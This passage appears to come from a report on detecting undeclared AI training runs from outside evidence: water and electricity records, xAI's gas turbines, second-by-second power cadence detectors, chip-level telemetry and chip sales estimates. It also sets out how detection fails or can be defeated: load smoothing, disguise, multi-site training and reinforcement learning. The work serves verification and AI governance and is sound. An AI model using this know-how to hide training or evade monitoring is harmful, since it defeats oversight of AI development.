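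The reporters could make the connection because they already knew where and when OpenAI had trained the model. Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors for OpenAI in 2020, but declined to tell the Associated Press where it was. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed the Iowa location only in late May 2023, about nine months after the training ended. Without that knowledge, an observer reading the water record in August 2022 would have seen a group of data centers using a lot of water in a hot month. That observation is probably about as likely without a secret training run as with one.

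Water is also a poor measure of how much computing a site does. Microsoft's figures for the year to June 2025 allow a comparison between places. The average power and the water per megawatt-hour follow from the company's annual totals:

| Location | Electricity (MWh) | Average power (MW) | Water withdrawn (megalitres) | Litres per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 954,206 | 109 | 981 | 1,028 |
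| Quincy, Washington | 1,381,569 | 158 | 1,292 | 935 |
| Des Moines | 2,152,335 | 246 | 264 | 123 |
| Dublin | 1,308,581 | 149 | 18 | 14 |

Phoenix used about 75 times as much water per unit of electricity as Dublin, so an investigator would have to know a site's climate and cooling system before drawing conclusions from its water use. The record is more informative at a single site with a stable cooling system. The figures also seem sound, since the 264 megalitres for Des Moines, about 69.7 million gallons, are within 2% of the utility's total for calendar year 2024.

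New designs will weaken this evidence further. Microsoft says its standard for 2026 and beyond is a closed loop that circulates liquid to each chip without evaporating any. The company compares the annual water use of its latest data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to that of a typical restaurant.

### Gas turbines at xAI's data centers

While xAI's data center in South Memphis was running, outsiders compared a permit application with photographs and found a large discrepancy. The data center, later known as Colossus, was xAI's first there and opened in June 2024. The local utility could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In January 2025 the company applied for air permits for 15 turbines that it said would be permanent, according to Gas Outlook.

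The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which opposes the turbines, then obtained aerial photographs showing 35 of them at the site. Data Center Dynamics described this as more than double the 15 that xAI had permission to operate, but xAI had only applied for permission at that point. SELC stated in *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* that the company had no permit.

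An installed turbine may be idle. xAI replied that it was operating only 15, according to Memphis mayor Paul Young, whose account appears in HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*. Thermal images that SELC commissioned in April 2025 showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, and SELC argued that this disproved the claim that xAI was merely storing the rest. A turbine stays warm for a while after it stops, and the images come from a single flight, but 33 warm turbines are still hard to reconcile with only 15 in use. Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) repeated in May that nearly all of them had been running.

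Patrick Anderson, a senior SELC attorney, later told Floodlight (*'A different set of rules'*) that the group had hoped the health department would step in but it never did. The dispute then moved to nearby Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed turbines to power Colossus 2. On January 15, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency clarified that turbines of this kind need permits. DroneXL (2026) reported that thermal images taken nearly two weeks later showed at least 15 still running. Mississippi's environmental regulator considered them portable equipment, exempt under state law.

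The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice in February that it intended to sue over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* put the number of unpermitted turbines at 27. The NAACP later filed suit and asked for an injunction. Its lawyers said in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that xAI had added more turbines.

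On October 30, 2026, federal judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over its turbines. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. A judge also rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the suit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

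For someone checking an insider's allegation, the Memphis images are strong evidence that a site was operating and using more on-site power than the paperwork suggested. They don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering requests. Relying on permit files alone is also risky, because xAI applied for a permit about seven months after the data center opened, and a search of those files would have missed a 90-day run in the meantime.

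### Steady loads that are not AI

Many kinds of customers use a great deal of electricity day and night, so an investigator can't identify AI training from that pattern alone. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, but the exceptions Koopmanschap and Barten list include data centers, cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses.

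Cryptocurrency mines and aluminium smelters can use as much electricity as AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW. The largest had a capacity of 500 MW. Epoch AI compares the biggest planned data centers with aluminium smelters in Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, which use 1.2 and 1.6 GW.

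By comparison, Epoch AI's database lists 99 large AI data centers worldwide. The two counts cover different years and areas, but they suggest that mining alone produces about as many steady loads as large AI sites do. A detector that flagged every large, steady load as training would have a very high false-alarm rate. It would also miss some AI data centers, since Epoch AI expects power use to fluctuate far more for inference and research than for training.

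Combining the electricity record with an overhead image would let an investigator quickly rule out a smelter or a paper mill, which looks nothing like a data center. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to exclude because they are also long buildings full of computers and fans. Data centers that run websites, store files or process payments are harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a load does not identify a facility as AI-specific, which seems right even for sites of several hundred megawatts.

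### Why a monthly total cannot isolate training

Suppose the investigator already knows that a site holds AI chips and obtains its monthly electricity total. The example run from the first section, at 130 MW of IT power, would use the following in a 30-day month:

130 MW × 720 hours = 93,600 MWh

A site serving customers might draw 170 MW during busy hours and 90 MW at night. If it spent equal time at each level, it would average 130 MW and use 93,600 MWh in a 30-day month, the same as a site drawing a steady 130 MW. The monthly total doesn't show when the site used the power.

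Some bills for large customers also list peak demand. Average demand divided by peak demand is the load factor, which would be 76% for the inference site and close to 100% for a training run that never paused. But a high load factor could also mean that the operator fills quiet hours with experiments or reinforcement learning to keep expensive chips in use. Hourly readings would distinguish some of these cases, and much faster measurements might distinguish more.

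An electricity total could still be useful if it rose sharply when the alleged run began. But it would barely change if the company moved chips from other jobs to the run, and it could also rise because the company was busier for some other reason. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically consume 60–80% of their capacity, a range that allows for considerable ordinary variation. At Colossus 2, which has 946 MW of IT power, going from 60% to 80% would add about 189 MW, well above the 130 MW of the example run.

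Ordinary growth can also hide a training run in annual electricity totals. With cooling and other building loads included, the example run would use roughly 337 to 393 GWh in 90 days, or 16–18% of the electricity that Microsoft reported for Des Moines in the year to June 2025. The company's total electricity use in North America grew by 26% that year. If Des Moines grew at the same rate, the ordinary increase was about 440 GWh, more than the entire run would use. Microsoft published these figures in July 2026, more than a year after the period ended, which is too late to check an allegation about a run in progress.

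### Power generated on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on site and used without passing through the utility's meter. Developers build their own gas plants mainly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. If a site uses both grid and on-site power, the utility's records will understate its total consumption. For example, Epoch AI reports that xAI's Colossus began with hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power and later used grid electricity at off-peak times and its own generators at peak times.

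This practice has spread quickly. When Epoch AI published its article, it knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that announced behind-the-meter capacity passed 100 GW in October 2026, up from about 90 GW in June. Amazon plans a 7.65 GW gas plant for a data center campus in West Texas. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas generation, using its own definition, which may be broader.

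Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Thomas works on a tracker of more than 100 such plants, which classifies each generating unit as announced, permitted, under construction, operating or cancelled. Status matters because a turbine that has only been announced can't power a training run. Operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled.

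A gas plant creates its own records. An air permit may list the make, model and number of the engines, and sometimes the firm output, which is the power the plant can reliably deliver to the data center. The plant also needs a gas supply, which at gigawatt scale would require major infrastructure such as a large pipeline, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a site's maximum power from these documents than from a grid connection, but they lose the utility's record of how much electricity the site used.

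Someone still has to look for the documents, because even a large project can go almost unnoticed. Thomas describes a gas plant in West Jordan, Utah, that belongs to the data center company Novva and recently began operating with almost no media attention. It is one of the largest behind-the-meter projects now running in the United States. A satellite image from August 2026 shows four finished blocks of gas engines, and nothing suggests that anyone hid them.

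### Training spread across several sites

Electricity records are harder to interpret when a company trains one model at several sites, because no single bill covers the whole run. Epoch AI has worked out how a company might do this for a 10 GW training run, which needs far more power than any single site can supply today. Its design places data centers near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States and links them with 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each plant has roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

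Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of training data. The sites would then combine their results and apply the same change to every copy, much as the chips within one data center do. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and the exchange of results about 0.22 seconds. Even if computing stopped during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. In 100 days it would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 160 times as much as the example run.

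The design is a feasibility study, and Epoch AI doubts that those power plants would have that much spare capacity. It expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they need more power than one location can provide. But smaller versions already exist. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

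An investigator who looked at one of the 23 sites would see a data center using a few hundred megawatts. Each site would be easy to find, because even the smallest is about 30 times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. It would be hard to show that all 23, in different states and with different utilities, were working on the same model. Their combined capacity would be the most that such a run could use, but the sites could just as well be doing unrelated jobs.

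The fibre links would themselves be evidence. Each would need to carry about 6 petabits per second, some 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million to lay the fibre, typically underground along major highways. This is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, but the network would be a large construction project that needs permits in several states. A company may also announce such a network, as Microsoft has done with its plan to connect AI data centers in different regions for training.

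A high-capacity link between two sites shows that a company could train one model across both, but doesn't prove that it is doing so, since the same fibre can carry customers' data or copies of finished models. The absence of such a link would count against an allegation of pretraining across distant sites. It would be weaker evidence if the alleged run consisted mainly of reinforcement learning, because sites can generate the model's attempts separately and exchange much less information.

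## Second-by-second power changes as a sign of training

A monthly electricity total can't separate training from inference. A meter that takes several readings a second can help distinguish them by picking up the training cadence, a rise and fall in power about once a second. Engineers have recorded this cadence at real facilities, and a detector built for it performs very well in simulation. The main difficulties are that few outsiders have suitable readings and that the cadence looks the same whether or not the company has announced the run.

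### Why training has a cadence and inference usually does not

Power rises and falls in this rhythm because the chips have to exchange results before each new step. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, report that a chip can draw close to its maximum rated power while computing and fall close to its idle level during the exchange. The paper, by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on racks of H100s. The fluctuations in that job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), which corresponds to cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second. Power can dip for longer when a job saves a copy of the model.

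The shape of the cycle also varies. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes brief dips during the exchange, bursts of computing separated by short idle intervals, and a sustained square wave. A detector therefore works better if it looks for regular repetition rather than one particular shape.

An outside meter can register the cadence only because the chips change together. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts:

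in step: 10,000 × 300 W = 3 MW

independently: √10,000 × 300 W = 30 kW

Independent fluctuations mostly cancel, so the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of chips. Inference is closer to the independent case because servers answering different users don't need to be synchronized. Each server generates text in steps, but the work per step changes as the server adds new requests and drops finished ones.

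If all 130 MW of the example run's IT power fell by about 30% during each exchange, the drop would be about 39 MW, roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this 30% figure, which comes from a model of training power in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) that draws on published measurements. If every chip went fully idle, the drop could approach 100 MW, since Mughees and colleagues put idle power at 20–25% of the maximum.

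### Dominion Energy's 0.40 Hz pattern

The best public evidence from a working facility comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. It measures its grid with phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that typically report voltage and current 30 or more times a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a record covering about a year showed a customer's computing load rising and falling at about 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. The pattern had looked like power swings after an outage and was first interpreted as a stability problem in the grid.

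The mistake is understandable, because other equipment can also produce what looks like grid instability. *Dynamic Performance Analysis of an Inverter-Based PV Plant during Sunrises and Sunsets* (Pudasaini, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solar plant that set off an oscillation alarm for about 40 minutes at sunset. The plant's own controls caused the oscillation by behaving erratically as its output approached zero. An outsider with a short record and no knowledge of the site should expect to make worse mistakes than a utility's engineers, who can at first misread a pattern on their own network.

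*When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a 100 MW AI training load on Dominion's network. A two-month record shows power oscillations at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz. The second frequency is double the first, as expected from a single repeating cycle that is not a smooth wave. Both oscillations disappear on July 22. The pattern changes abruptly every few days, and some patterns return after days or weeks. Mishra and colleagues attribute these shifts to changes in how the operator schedules jobs, divides work among chips and configures training.

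They also developed a method for dating these changes automatically. In a three-hour stretch from July 2025, it found ten changes, which marked the start and end of all five bursts of a faster fluctuation reaching 7 Hz. They checked the result against a plot of the spectrum. This shows that the method can divide a record sensibly, but identifying what the chips were doing in each part would require the operator's job log.

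If such changes come often, a match between one of them and the date when an insider says a run began is weak evidence. Suppose they occurred at random, once every four days on average. A change would then fall within a day of any chosen date about 39% of the time, so a match would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.5.

The frequency could be a better test. It is one divided by the time per training step, so an insider who reported that each step of the alleged run took 2.5 seconds would predict a line at 0.40 Hz. Few people outside the company could guess the step time, although other runs on the same hardware might have similar ones.

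### Following a line that moves

Facility-scale power measurements are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues developed their detector on simulated power records. They had to allow for a drifting cadence, because every chip waits for the slowest one, and overheating chips or congested network links can slow a whole run for tens of seconds to hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency will lose the signal when the cadence drifts.

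Their detector works in four steps:

1. Cut the power record into frames. A five-minute record gives 36 frames of 16 seconds each, overlapping by half.
2. Find each frame's spectrum, which is the strength of the fluctuation at each frequency. The detector uses 23 narrow bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and measures on a logarithmic scale how far each one stands above the frame's median.
3. Follow a slowly moving line. The detector searches for the path through the frames that collects the most strength, and subtracts a penalty each time the path moves to another frequency.
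4. Compare the path's score with a threshold. A score above the threshold counts as a detection.

The score of a path is:

score = (sum of strengths along the path − sum of frequency jumps, in bands) / number of frames

The detector uses the highest score of any path. A cadence that drifts slowly keeps a high score because the path bends to follow it. Noise also has brief peaks, but they are scattered across frequencies, and the penalties for jumping between them cancel most of the gain. In one simulated inference record, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

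Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1% and tested it on 200 simulated five-minute records with a large training run and 200 without one. In the training records, the large run accounted for 90% of the peak load, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. In the comparison records, inference replaced the large run and the small jobs remained. The detector found every training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. The better of two fixed-frequency tests found 98% of runs when the cadence did not drift, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 Hz.

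On these figures, the likelihood ratio of a detection is at least 0.96 / 0.01 = 96, which would be very strong evidence that a large synchronised run was under way rather than inference. This ratio is uncertain, partly because a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in 200 records means only two false alarms. The true rate at that threshold could easily be a few times higher or lower.

A more serious problem is that the records are synthetic. The training half of the simulation follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real traces. They deliberately made the simulated inference noisy, which should make the test harder. But the false-alarm rate depends on how accurate the inference model is, and real inference may contain regular patterns that the model lacks.

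Dominion's measurements also suggest that the simulated training runs were too narrow a sample. The simulated runs had cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, which excludes the measured 0.40 Hz, although the detector does search that frequency. In the simulation, a job with a 0.40 Hz cadence would be a fine-tuning job.

The meter can be modest, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because when power rises and falls once a second, each average covers a full cycle and the changes cancel out.

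### One alarm is not enough

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but an investigator watching a site would apply the test over and over. There are 288 five-minute windows in a day:

288 × 0.01 = 2.88 expected false alarms a day

If the windows were independent, a site doing only inference would have a 94% chance of producing at least one false alarm each day. Over 90 days it would produce about 259 false alarms. An investigator who treated the first alarm as proof would eventually accuse almost every site.

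The solution is to set a rule for the whole period, such as a minimum number of alarms. If the windows are independent, ten or more false alarms would occur on fewer than one day in a thousand, while a run that the detector caught in 96% of windows would produce about 276 alarms in a day. The drawback of counting is that the investigator has to fix the observation period in advance.

Kimpson and colleagues prefer a rule that lets the investigator stop at any time. They compare each window's score with scores from 5,000 simulated windows without a large run, and calculate p, roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. They then convert p into a weight and multiply the weights together as the windows accumulate:

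weight = 1 / (2√p)

An ordinary window with p = 0.5 has a weight of about 0.7 and lowers the product. A window that beats all 5,000 comparisons has a weight of about 35. Under the rule, the investigator declares training when the product exceeds 1,000, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long they watch. Two windows that beat every comparison give a product of about 1,250, so an obvious run could trigger the rule within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the rule produced three false alarms, about as many as expected.

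This guarantee depends on the windows being independent, which real ones may not be. If a company ran the same training-like batch job every night, the job would cause many false alarms in a row, and multiplying the weights would quickly produce high confidence in a wrong answer. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating the rule on the facility's own records. Those records must come from a time when nobody was training there, and an outsider is unlikely to have them.

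### Sensors closer to the chip

Experiments on real hardware have also distinguished training from other work, but their sensors were inside or right next to the chip. The table shows how much these conditions differ from those of a facility meter.

| Study | Where the sensor sits | Readings per second | Test data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Electricity supply to a facility or rack | At least 2 | Simulated; 200 five-minute records per class | At least 96% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |
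| Gargiulo and Kulp | Clamped around the supply cables of one H200 | 10 million | 930 five-second recordings | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters built into the chip | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false-alarm rate |
| Kimpson | Clamped to the supply of one H200 | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 scored training episodes detected |

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They trained a classifier to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and tested it on language models it had not been trained on. The most distinctive part of training was the update to the model's parameters, which doesn't happen in inference. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip draws less power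 than it does while computing. Every training recording in the test contained at least one full update, so the result doesn't show how well the method works on a recording that captures only part of a training step.

Most of the useful signal was below about 20,000 Hz. That is far slower than the probe's 10 million readings a second, but thousands of times faster than the changes a facility meter could detect. The 97% result is therefore weak evidence of what a utility could learn from its own sensors.

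In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine counters Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Their work covers more kinds of hardware and 162 workloads. The classifier correctly identified 98.9% of training cases and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 32 for a single positive result. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained the classifier on one data center chip and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on consumer graphics cards and tested it on data center chips.

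A cloud provider could in principle use these counters to learn what its customers are doing without exposing their models or data. An outsider can't use them directly, because the owner of the hardware controls the software that reads them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's supply current while it does that. The monitor then flags anything that differs from those recordings. In the test, the declared work was inference and idling, and the monitor raised an alarm when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 training episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

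The result depends heavily on the quality of the reference recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip later spent idle. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips would add up to more than 11,000 an hour, so a verifier would need a rule for combining results across chips as well as across windows.

Across these experiments, deliberate disguise generally lowered detection rates, and most forms of it also made training slower or less efficient.

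A facility meter requires less access than any of the chip sensors, but no one has yet published a test of one on a large cluster doing known work. Measurements on a single chip can't replace such a test, because the large, regular power swings come from many chips waiting for one another. On one heavily loaded A100, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found regular power swings of only about 0.4%.

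### Other causes of a regular cycle

The facility detector looks for a regular power cycle, but workloads other than training can also produce one. The most important confound is probably batch inference, in which a company runs a model over millions of documents or test questions at once, with no users waiting for answers. The chips then repeat similar work in step, and their power may rise and fall as it does in training. A group of servers that only reads users' prompts can also develop a regular cycle under steady load. AI companies routinely do both, but the simulated inference included neither.

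Chips also have power-management systems that can oscillate by themselves. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that appeared whenever the load varied. This range includes Dominion's 0.40 Hz, but such oscillations are unlikely to explain the Dominion pattern because the controllers on different chips should act independently. Their combined effect would grow only with the square root of the number of chips and would be small in a 100 MW facility.

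Other electrical equipment can produce regular cycles at higher frequencies. At a Dominion data center that was not an AI training site, an unstable backup power system caused oscillations above 14 Hz for more than two hours. Mishra and colleagues' method also detected a nearby electric arc furnace in the same record. An analyst could distinguish both from a training cycle near 1 Hz by their frequency.

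Smaller training jobs are harder to exclude because they also have a training cadence. The detector tolerated them in simulation, but each used only about 1% of the peak load. A company that openly fine-tunes its products on a larger share of a site would legitimately trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues note that a separate energy measurement would be needed to tell which run a line belongs to and how large that run is.

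Site size creates the opposite problem, because the example run would use only about a seventh of a site as large as Colossus 2. In simulation, the detector still found the main run when its share fell to 20%, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test smaller shares.

Reinforcement learning could make the detector miss a run. The simulation covered pretraining-style runs, fine-tuning and inference, but not reinforcement learning, much of which resembles inference. The parameter updates might produce a cadence for short periods, and the alternation between generating and updating could be too slow for the frequencies the detector searches. Companies now use reinforcement learning heavily, so finding no cadence would be weak evidence against an alleged run unless the insider had specified pretraining.

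### Equipment that smooths the load

Utilities don't want loads of this size rising and falling every second, because the swings can reinforce natural oscillations in the grid and faster ones can damage the shafts of power-station turbines. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) lists several limits that grid companies have proposed. American Transmission Company would allow oscillations of at most 25 MW from peak to trough, and the Texas grid operator ERCOT would prohibit repeated changes of more than 10 MW within five seconds. The example run's estimated swing of 39 MW would exceed both limits.

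Choukse and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the swings. Software can give chips filler calculations when their power use starts to drop, firmware can stop a chip's power use from falling below a set level, and batteries in the racks can supply power during the peaks and recharge during the dips. A company may install smoothing equipment simply to get a grid connection, so an investigator should not treat it as a sign of secrecy.

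Partial smoothing might leave enough of the cadence to detect. Cutting a 39 MW swing to 10 MW removes about three-quarters of it, which falls between two cases tested in the simulations. Removing half of the signal at the cadence's frequency reduced the detection rate by at most two percentage points, while removing 90–100% at some frequencies lowered it to between 45% and 63%. A battery large enough to cancel the swing entirely would make the outside meter's readings flat. A second meter between the battery and the chips would still record the cadence, but installing it would require access to the site.

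As these limits spread, regular power swings at the grid connection will probably become a less reliable sign of training. A flat power draw could then come from inference, training with smoothed power use, or a steady industrial load.

### Who has fast enough measurements

Utilities are in the best position to detect these changes. Their ordinary control systems update every one to five seconds, which is too slow, but phasor measurement units (PMUs) typically report 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Chatterjee and colleagues say that most transmission utilities use PMUs and that the devices work well between 0.1 and 2 Hz, which includes most of the range where a training run's cadence would appear.

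Phasor measurement units (PMUs) are less reliable at higher frequencies. In October 2024, PMU data from a cryptocurrency mine in Texas indicated an oscillation of about 7.5 Hz and 25 MW. A faster recorder at the same site showed the oscillation was actually about 23 Hz and 50 MW. Such recorders usually save data only after a disturbance, so they may hold no continuous record of a normal training run.

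The new limits should give utilities more reason to watch for a cadence. Southern Company, for example, limits a site's fluctuations to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz and evaluates them in steps of 0.1 Hz. Checking a site against that limit uses much the same calculation as the second step of the detector. However, the sensor has to be close to the site's own connection, and on-site generation may supply part of the load without passing the sensor. An outsider also might not be able to obtain such a record lawfully.

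Utilities might also be able to connect several sites to one run. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a measure of how closely the power at different sites moves together. If N sites vary by equal amounts and every pair has the same correlation ρ, then:

synchronisation index = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With three sites, the index is 0.33 if they vary independently, 0.8 if their correlation is 0.7, and 1 if they move exactly together. The method needs only one reading a second because its target is shared episodes lasting 10 to 30 seconds, not the cadence itself.

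Chaudhary and colleagues tested the index on a simulated grid with three AI data centers, where it separated shared episodes from normal operation by a wide margin. It is a promising way to investigate a run spread across several sites, but different utilities may serve those sites and would have to combine their data. Shared cooling cycles or patterns of demand can also raise the index.

FNET, a network run from the University of Tennessee, measures the grid from farther away, tracking its frequency with sensors at many locations. Warmack, Boyaci and Wilson (2025), in *Third-Party Sensor Data as a Service*, show that FNET and two other sensor networks all detected a sudden loss of load in the eastern United States. A training cadence involves a much smaller change in load. When about 3,800 MW of data center load left the grid in July 2026, the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. If it had started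 at exactly 60 Hz, a proportional change for the example run's 39 MW would be about 0.001 Hz. A swing that reverses within a second would probably have even less effect, unless it matched a natural oscillation of the grid. Even if a distant sensor detected the cadence, identifying the site that caused it would still be hard.

Household sensors are more numerous. Whisker Labs sells Ting, a plug-in home sensor that monitors voltage and electrical arcing. It also reports harmonic distortion, a measure of how far the voltage departs from a smooth wave. Bloomberg's December 2024 analysis of Whisker Labs data, *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse*, found that more than three-quarters of the highly distorted readings in the United States came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, questioned the accuracy and underlying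 assumptions of Whisker Labs' claims.

The significance of the Bloomberg figure depends on what share of all the sensors are within 50 miles of a data center. That share may be high, because data centers often cluster near large cities, where many households are too. Even a strong correlation between distortion and proximity to data centers wouldn't show that the data centers caused it, since they may just be in areas with many other heavy users of electricity.

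A more basic problem is that harmonic distortion doesn't measure the power changes that could identify training. US grid voltage completes 60 cycles a second, and harmonic distortion describes the shape of each cycle, whereas a training cadence is a change in power over many cycles. A data center's power supplies can distort the voltage in the same way whether its chips are training a model or answering requests, and so can other electronic equipment. Warmack and colleagues also show excess distortion unrelated to computing, in Denver during a geomagnetic storm in 2024.

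A household sensor that stored fast voltage readings might, in principle, pick up the rhythm of a nearby training run, since large power swings can make the local voltage flicker. Detecting that rhythm would require separating the data center's effect from the effects of the home's appliances and everything else on the local grid. A distortion reading alone is about as likely near a busy inference site as near a training site, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

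## Chip deliveries and ownership

A power sensor works only near the site, but chip sales leave evidence elsewhere, starting months before the run. A frontier run needs many chips, and only a few firms can make their main parts, so outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist and roughly who bought them. These estimates are sometimes enough to show that an alleged run was impossible.

### From factory to data center

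The AI chip supply chain has the fewest companies at its start. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. It also dominates the packaging that joins the logic to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes an attempt to estimate the share of these three inputs that went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

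| Step | Who keeps the detailed record | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic | TSMC | Total revenue, analysts' estimates of each designer's share |
| Memory and packaging | The three memory makers and TSMC | Much the same |
| Sale by the chip supplier | Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom | Quarterly revenue, comments on products and large customers |
| Server assembly | Firms such as Dell and Supermicro | Company-wide revenue |
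| Licensed export | The licensing government | Rules, and sometimes totals |
| Installation | The owner and the site's operator | Announcements, images |

The records become less public as the chips get closer to their user. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its invoice may list an assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Exports can also create a government record. IFP, a US think tank, notes that before US agencies allow an export to a Chinese buyer, they must assess whether the order would take supply away from American customers.

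### Estimating sales from company accounts

Most suppliers don't publish the number of chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the revenue in its quarterly accounts:

chips sold = AI chip revenue × share of revenue from one model / average price

Estimating the number of chips sold from revenue requires assuming a price per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or about 4.2 million at $30,000.

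Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Errors of 8% and 15% are respectable for a method that relies largely on financial accounts and press reports, but the comparison is not a fully independent check because Epoch AI also used Huang's figures to choose its price ranges.

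Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through Broadcom. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and about 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google and divides it by the price per chip to estimate how many TPUs Google bought. It estimates prices from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin, which gives a range of $9,800 to $14,700 for the v7 TPU.

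Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon was far too high. In early January 2026 it put total deliveries of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 2.5 million, extrapolating from two large data centers. A month later Amazon disclosed that the number was 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing capacity of an H100, so the error was roughly 720,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times the size of the 100,000-chip example run.

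### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among owners, starting with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It then takes each customer's share from analysts' estimates and adjusts it to fit that customer's capital spending. For 2025, it estimates shares of about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, and 9% each for Amazon and Google.

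Figures for these shares can differ between sources by more chips than a large training run uses. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024. In January of that year, Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000, but it never confirmed whether it did.

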